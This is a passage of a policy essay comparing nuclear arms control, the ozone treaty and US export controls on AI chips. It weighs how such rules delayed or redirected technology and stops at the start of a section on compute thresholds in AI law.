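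New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in early 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated, and that no talks are under way. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Kimball notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

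### Countries that waited and countries that gave up

In some countries, controls mostly delayed nuclear weapons. North Korea froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 under an agreement with the United States, but still built a bomb. Sanctions and supplier controls probably slowed Pakistan too, though nobody knows by how many years. Iran has been close to a weapon for a long time but, as far as outsiders know, has not built one. It is not yet clear whether controls will have prevented an Iranian bomb or only delayed it.

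According to Bell's (2023) summary of historical research, the United States coerced or persuaded other countries, including West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan, to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes. Decades later, none of these four has nuclear weapons. This changed who controls the technology, so it counts as a change of trajectory rather than a postponement.

A long enough delay can also lead a country to abandon its weapons programme. Libya sought a bomb for some three decades, with little success, and in 2003 its government gave up the programme in exchange for better relations with the West. If fissile material had been easy to make, Libya would probably have built a weapon before it had a reason to abandon the programme.

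It is harder to say whether these changes would survive the end of the rules, because the NPT and the American threat of sanctions are still in force. Miller argues that restraint lasts only as long as a country depends on the United States and believes its threats and promises. South Korea has the industry to restart a nuclear weapons program if it stops trusting American protection. An H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Miller's work cites Trump's abandonment of the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how easily one president can discard another's commitments. Miller (2019) recommended prompt and meaningful sanctions relief, so that a country that strikes a bargain gets what it was promised. New START's expiry will be a more direct test of what happens when a nuclear limit ends, but the latest warhead estimates predate it.

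### From plutonium to chips

Advanced AI chips resemble plutonium in some ways that matter to regulators. They are hard to make, and a few companies dominate their production. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest circuits. Large data centres are also difficult to hide, because they fill buildings and use as much electricity as a town. Operators could declare their sites and record the chips they buy, move and scrap, and inspectors could check the chips against those records. US export controls already take advantage of the small number of suppliers, and proposals for verifying an international pause in AI development borrow from nuclear safeguards.

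A significant quantity would be much harder to define for chips than for uranium, because chips and training methods keep improving. Uranium does not improve, so the IAEA still uses the values it published in 1980 for highly enriched and low-enriched uranium. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years and that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. After four years, a developer could match the work of 10,000 of today's chips with about 160. A limit on chips can therefore slow the most advanced developers, who need ever more compute, for longer than it can prevent others from reaching any fixed capability.

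Civilian use is a bigger obstacle to controlling AI chips than to controlling nuclear materials. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, and a state would need months to turn it into bomb parts, which gives inspectors time to detect the attempt. The same AI chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon without being moved. Inspectors could learn who is able to train a large model by counting chips, but they would need some view of the computations to know who is doing it.

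People can also copy software freely, whereas every additional bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium. A developer needs a large cluster to train a frontier model, but anyone who steals or downloads the finished model can skip that step. They still need chips to run it, and many to run it at scale, but far fewer than the developer used to train it.

The NPT also allowed the leading powers to keep their weapons, on the theory that each additional nuclear state makes war more likely. A similar bargain for AI would limit how many countries could misuse powerful models. It would do much less to prevent developers from losing control of a model, because the exempt countries would build the most capable models and probably have the first serious accidents.

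## The ozone treaty and the invention of substitutes

Nuclear controls limited how many countries had the bomb but did not change the bomb itself. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that restricts chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, also affected what companies invented. An economist has since measured the size of that effect.

### Why industry stopped looking for substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers first sold them in 1928 to replace refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and later used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners, and to clean microchips. CFCs are cheap, non-toxic and so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses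 it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, described the danger CFCs posed to the ozone layer in 1974. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries soon banned CFC spray cans. These bans cost little because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. The CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to replace, and in 1980 US industry blocked a proposal to freeze the remaining uses. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) recounts that some manufacturers began researching substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two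 to five times as much as CFCs, and few customers would have paid the difference without regulation.

### How the treaty made joining worthwhile

In 1985 scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFCs in half by 1998. Industry had lobbied against a full ban, and diplomats failed to get one. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete phase-out and added more chemicals to the treaty.

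Every country benefits from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it helps pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals to others. Suppose ten countries can each make a cut that costs 4 and is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 4, for a net gain of 6. A country that drops out saves 4 and loses only 1, so its net gain rises to 9. Every country has this same incentive to drop out, so the agreement collapses.

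A self-enforcing treaty gives countries an incentive to join and comply even though no world government can make them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits the Montreal Protocol's success largely to a ban on trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. For example, if dropping out saves a country a net 3 and trade with each member is worth 0.5, a country that leaves nine others loses 4.5 in trade and does better to stay. An outsider facing only four members would lose 2 in trade, so it would still stay out. A grant of 2 towards the cost of complying would reduce its saving from staying out to 1, so it would join.

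The treaty used both incentives. From 1990 rich countries paid into a Multilateral Fund that covered poorer countries' compliance costs, and by July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion. Poorer countries also got easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point. India, which had planned to produce more CFCs, held out until 1992. It then joined because its potential export market was shrinking and the treaty offered payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough.

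The treaty also limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. If it had limited only production, a member could have closed its CFC factories and imported the same chemicals. The cuts were permanent, so a company building a factory to make substitutes could expect a market for decades. Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose first targets covered only five years, while a coal plant lasts 40 or 50.

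### Research before and after 1987

Good substitutes had to resemble CFCs but contain less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, which does much less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which contains no chlorine.

Dugoua listed 14 such molecules and searched for their names in about 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, she compared the molecules with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. She chose the 28 pollutants whose patent or article counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the molecules before 1987.

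Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before the treaty, and the numbers were barely rising. From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400 percent over the earlier average of 5.4. The increase in articles was more than 500 percent.

Many patents named several substitutes, so this method counted them more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as a single group and compared it with a weighted blend of pollutants that had tracked it closely before the treaty. The estimated increases were smaller, at 135 percent for patents and 177 percent for articles. These lower estimates are safer to rely on, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

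Consumers' fear of the ozone hole does not seem to explain the rise in patents, because patents also increased sharply for most of the substitutes used only in industrial processes that shoppers never see. The treaty's effect is harder to separate from the effects of what followed. The estimates include the later amendments and the national laws that carried them out. In March 1988 scientists also established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and some large countries might then have passed their own bans even without the treaty. Dugoua answers that governments had taken no costly steps alone before 1987, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that they would have acted without a treaty.

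### Did the substitutes come first?

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that industry already had substitutes, so governments were agreeing to something easy. This is partly true. Chemists had known most of the substitute molecules for decades, industry was already making HCFC-22 on a large scale, and users could cheaply reduce their consumption of CFCs by recycling them or wasting less.

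But even when companies knew a substitute's molecular structure, they still had to find out whether it was toxic, how to make it cheaply, and whether it would work in existing equipment. HCFC-22 was too toxic for many uses. If companies had secretly solved these problems before 1987, they would have had a strong reason to file patents as soon as the treaty created a market, before a competitor did. Dugoua found instead that patenting rose gradually over several years, and that 87 percent of the companies that patented substitutes after the treaty had never done so before. The two leading companies, DuPont and Allied, did file some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start on parts of the problem.

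This also helps with a puzzle in treaty theory. Barrett's earlier models predict that many countries will join a self-enforcing treaty only when the cuts are so cheap that they would have made most of them anyway. Dugoua points out that these models hold the cost of cutting constant. If a modest first treaty forces companies to do research, the next cut becomes cheaper and governments can agree to more. In the ten-country example, halving the cost of a cut from 4 to 2 reduces the temptation to leave from 3 to 1. By this reasoning, the 50 percent target of 1987 was useful mainly because it made the full phase-out affordable a few years later.

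### How a temporary rule can have a permanent effect

Economists call the underlying idea directed technical change. Researchers go where they expect the best return, and prices and rules can alter where that is. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a model of an economy that combines a clean input, Y_c, and a dirty one, Y_d, into total output Y:

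Y = (Y_c^((ε−1)/ε) + Y_d^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ε is very large, the formula is close to simple addition, and a unit of clean input can replace a unit of dirty input. When ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of the other.

In each period, scientists choose whether to work on the dirty or the clean technology, and a success improves that technology by a fixed percentage, say 10. If the dirty technology has a quality of 100 and the clean one 20, a success adds 10 units to the dirty technology but only 2 to the clean one. The dirty input also has the larger market, so scientists keep choosing it and the gap widens. A tax on the dirty input or a subsidy for clean research can reverse their choice. Once the clean technology has advanced far enough,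 it offers the better return without help, and the government can withdraw the policy without scientists going back to the dirty one.

This happens only if the two inputs are close substitutes. If they are weaker substitutes, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the policy has to be permanent, and if they are complements, the only way to avoid environmental disaster is to stop long-run growth. In their model, a policy that starts later also has to last longer, because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. Without regulation, research does not necessarily go in a good direction. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) estimates that markets may be steering it substantially in the wrong direction in industrial automation, health care and energy.

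### The substitutes that warmed the climate

HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 global use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), annual emissions were on course to almost triple between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Governments responded with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which requires countries to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent, the richer ones by 2036 and the rest by 2045 or 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it. Production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

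The substitution was still good for the climate overall, since CFCs are strong greenhouse gases too. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the Montreal Protocol had reduced greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. But the first treaty rewarded any molecule that spared ozone, whatever its other effects, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. They could at least use existing institutions. The Multilateral Fund now pays for the move away from HFCs, though perhaps too little. An expert panel put its needs for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

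### What moved, what changed and what lasted

Without the ozone treaty, the substitutes would probably have come years later, because companies had abandoned them by 1981 and showed little sign of returning to them before 1987. Nobody can say how many years later, or whether a worsening ozone hole would have forced the change anyway.

Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, and by 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances (Ozone Secretariat). The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the weather makes any single year a poor guide. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (World Meteorological Organization, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (27 million square kilometres) (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).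 NOAA (2026), the US government's atmospheric agency, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. Emissions from chemicals that factories still use as raw materials, and debris from spacecraft, could delay full recovery by up to a decade (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026).

It is less certain that the change would last without the treaty, because the treaty is still in force. Few manufacturers would now rebuild their product lines around CFCs. But in the 2010s scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make insulating foam, were rising again, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some producers evidently still thought CFCs were worth the risk of breaking the law. Emissions fell after the discovery. So in at least one use, the switch away from CFCs was not yet fully self-sustaining, and enforcement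 still mattered.

### What made redirection possible

Most importantly, CFCs had a substitute that did the same job at a tolerable cost. The chlorine in CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and chemists could remove most or all of the chlorine while keeping the properties that made CFCs good refrigerants.

CFC manufacturers had the most to lose from the treaty, but Barrett notes that they also had the best chance of developing the replacements, and that the treaty created a market for these by closing the market for CFCs. DuPont made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States in 1986, but they brought in only 2.2 percent of its revenue. By contrast, advanced models are nearly the whole business of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

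Enforcement was also relatively easy. Scientists can detect banned gases in the air, and customs officers can test a shipment for CFCs. The treaty's drafters had planned to ban trade in goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts found this unworkable, and governments dropped it. A trade ban on the products of a forbidden AI model would face the same difficulty, since software or a drug design may carry no trace of the model that helped make it.

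AI may not have an equivalent of a chlorine-free refrigerant. Customers pay for models that can plan, write code and work for hours without supervision, and the same abilities would make a model dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Nobody has yet shown how to remove the danger and keep the usefulness, although some researchers are working on alternative designs. If one of these designs did the same work at a similar price, a temporary rule might be enough to establish it under the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. If it did only part of the work, developers would have a reason to return to the more dangerous kind as soon as the rule ended.

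## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips to China. This is the largest attempt by any government to influence AI through compute, and after four years there is much evidence about its effects. The restrictions bind only foreign buyers, so American developers can still train models of any size on the restricted chips.

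### Why chips are the point of control

Advanced chips, like plutonium, are a physical bottleneck, whereas algorithms and researchers cross borders easily. Developers also need chips in very large numbers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processing units, the type of chip most developers use, and cites experts who think a frontier model could need millions by 2030. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. American law also reaches TSMC's factories in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

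The US restricts exports of finished chips, the machines that make chips, and high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. Without this memory, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. These restrictions can have opposite effects on Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have a reason to buy from Huawei, but Huawei has fewer chips to sell them if it cannot get the memory or the machines.

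### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute. A rule issued in October 2022 extended the controls to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower data links in China, the A800 and H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, stopped using link speed as a test, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the slower H20 to fit under the new limit.

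In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have capped exports of computing power to most countries and controlled the weights of some models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

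The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it required licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China, and Nvidia sold none there in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Officials allowed H20 sales again that summer. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, then suspended the change in November. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. Washington then approved limited sales of the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 and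 more memory.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies outside China also need a licence, a requirement that dates from 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Chinese company could still legally rent American chips in someone else's data centre abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this too by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

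Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

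The first effects came quickly. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

### How far China's compute trails

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for the research group Epoch AI. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so they used the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could support. They inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time. Their estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and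 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times Horinger's capacity. If compute doubles every six months, a 14-fold gap equals about 3.8 doublings (log₂ 14), or about 23 months of growth. The low and high estimates of Horinger's capacity give about 30 and 18 months.

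The estimated length of the gap also depends on the doubling time. Six months is the figure for training compute. The world's total AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson), which would make the gap 27 months. The capacity sold each quarter doubles only every nine months, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), which would make the gap 34 months. The slower rate may be the better guide to the next few years, since the stock of chips cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it. Meanwhile, the leading site has pulled further ahead. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 27 November, 18 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 in early 2028.

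These figures compare two sites, but each country has much more compute than its largest site holds. By August, Horinger had taken only about 11 percent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold. Colossus 2 serves four companies, so no single developer has all of it. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest sites, three of them Chinese, account for about 27 percent of the world's compute.

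Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In its baseline for 2027, the US total is six times the Chinese one, which would give Chinese companies about one seventh of the combined total. If compute doubles every six months, that gap equals 15 or 16 months of growth, considerably less than the comparison of the two sites suggests.

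Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon by itself. By the end of March 2026 it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips. Cottier and Bye rate each at 0.76 of an H100, so together they had less than half of Colossus 2's current capacity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. That would put Nvidia's computing output at about 100 times Huawei's. These figures are hard to reconcile with a Huawei executive's claim in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions.

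Export controls are only one cause of the shortfall. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese developers are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The controls may cause some of that difference, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them.

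### Why the models trail by less

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese data centres are. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead, Brookings estimates several months or more, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates up to nine months. However, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, place the best Chinese models at or near the frontier.

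Reports that give the gap as a percentage measure something different, the difference in test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 percent by October. Differences in scores shrink as models approach the top of the scale. If one model answers 94 percent of questions correctly and another 88 percent, the second is about 6 percent behind but makes twice as many mistakes.

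A developer with far less compute can stay close to the leader because methods improve, so matching last year's best model takes less compute than training it did. A country can also concentrate its chips on a few training runs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. A large stock of chips lets a country serve more users and run more experiments, but test comparisons of each country's best model don't measure either advantage.

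Distillation also narrows the gap. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones, which is cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce good answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

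Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Both companies have since tightened their limits, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*. How much distillation has narrowed the gap is disputed. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Anthropic wants the government to disrupt it, but also sells the models that rivals are copying. However much it has contributed, distillation mainly helps developers catch up rather than take the lead, because they need a stronger model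 to learn from.

Smuggling also helps China obtain restricted chips. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, almost nine times the chip power now operating at Horinger. Part of their evidence comes from customs statistics. China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. But the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Customs figures cannot show which chips are inside, and SemiAnalysis also relies on private sources.

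Enforcement was slow even where officials had a suspect. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after leaks made the matter public. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it remotely from abroad.

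So the lag of several months is the result of controls that let many chips through for four years. We can't infer from it how far behind Chinese models would be under effective controls.

### The industry that grew up behind the controls

In December 2026 DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a finished model is easier than training one because the work splits into many small jobs that do not need thousands of chips to work in sync. But using Huawei's chips to serve customers frees Nvidia chips for training.

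Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that training on Chinese chips has also begun, though it is unclear how far it has got. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder and a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Even if the claim is accurate, a model of that size is not necessarily at the frontier.

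Chip scarcity has also influenced what Chinese researchers work on. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their pursuit of other kinds of progress partly to constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's priorities. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance at great expense, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some of it.

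Chinese developers have also released many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its users may be unusually sensitive to price. But governments are also building on these models. Singapore's national model, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen. American hardware has helped Chinese models spread. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that data centres abroad use American chips to run them.

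The export controls probably sped up changes that were already under way. China was working on its own chips for years before the AI boom, and a company little known abroad has commercial reasons to give its model away. But the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to economise on compute and accept Huawei's weaker chips. The ozone treaty similarly led companies back to molecules that chemists had known for decades. Unlike that treaty, the controls were not designed to make companies choose a safer technology, and Chinese developers did not choose Huawei's chips for safety.

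China is now preparing its own controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable, so the draft may do little to slow the spread of Chinese models.

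### Eighteen days of export controls on a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

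The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. According to a Reuters report summarised by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, the letter also mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

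Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's directive suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an unprecedented use of export law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology, to restrict the use of a model. Customers receive Fable 5's answers but never its weights. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

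The day after the letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised that any business could run it regardless of borders. Within days, Rio de Janeiro's city government had published a model built on Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory was promoting its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three as responses to the American order. That may be true of the advertising, but training a frontier-class model takes much longer than a day, so GLM-5.2 must have been almost ready already. They argue more convincingly that foreign customers had learned they could lose an American model without notice, and that lifting the order gave them no reason to forget this.

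### A lead for one country or an industry for the other

Supporters think the controls give the United States a lead when it matters most. Anthropic argues that the chance to secure that lead will not last long and wants tighter limits on compute for Chinese laboratories. Rhodium Group links this position to the prospect that AI systems will soon do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which might turn a small lead into a decisive one. Many supporters also think the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows too, so in their view it needs a lead before it can be more cautious.

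Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, leads the opponents of the controls. They argue that the controls push China towards self-reliance, and that Washington would have more influence over a China that depended on American chips. That dependence would also earn Nvidia more money. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not sell chips, but they go further, arguing that three years of restrictions may have sped up the loss of the American lead by forcing China to develop a cheaper and more independent industry.

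Rhodium Group's scenarios help show what the two sides disagree about. They give the ratio of American compute to compute accessible to China in 2030 under two policies, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rental through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
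| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Chinese production grows weakly, strict enforcement makes the gap 3.4 times as wide, which equals about 11 months of growth at a six-month doubling time. If production grows strongly, strict enforcement adds only about four months. But if strict controls cause the strong growth, the fair comparison is between strict enforcement with strong growth and looser controls with weak growth. The gap is 5 to 1 in both cases, so on that assumption strict enforcement would gain the United States nothing by 2030.

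The best evidence on that assumption comes from Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than any Chinese chip they could get. A government that turns down better chips to build up its own industry will probably continue with or without American controls, which weakens the case for lifting them. The refusal may also be a result of the earlier controls, which gave Beijing good reason to expect that supplies could stop again. If so, critics may have been right about the 2022 controls but wrong that they should be lifted now. Huawei also cannot expand production quickly, even with loyal customers, while it is short of memory and advanced machinery.

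### Effects on the date, the outcome and what would remain

The controls delayed China's access to compute and, by some number of months, its best models. Nobody can say how many, because Chinese models already trailed before the controls began in October 2022 and Chinese companies also had less money. The controls did not postpone the arrival of frontier models, and they were never meant to. They may have brought it slightly forward, since chips that China could not buy were available to American companies when supply was short.

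The export restrictions affected the outcome, at least in who controls the technology. The United States has a larger share of the world's compute and China has a stronger domestic chip industry than they would have had without the restrictions. Whether catastrophe became less likely depends on things the restrictions do not govern, chiefly what American developers do with their lead.

If the US ended the controls, the delay would probably end too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if China could buy three million H200s in one year, its own factories would need until at least 2028 or 2029 to match them. Those chips would have about 37 times the capacity of Horinger. Beijing might again discourage its companies from buying, but it would then be choosing to prolong the shortage. Ending the controls would do much less to reverse the other changes. Huawei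 might lose some customers to Nvidia, but it would keep the engineers and software it has gained. No government can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

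## Compute thresholds in AI law

Export controls limit the compute that foreign developers can get, but not American developers. Laws in the European Union, California and New York instead set an amount of training compute, called a compute threshold, and impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed it. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its developer has to test it, report on it or publish information about it.

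### Why lawmakers chose training compute

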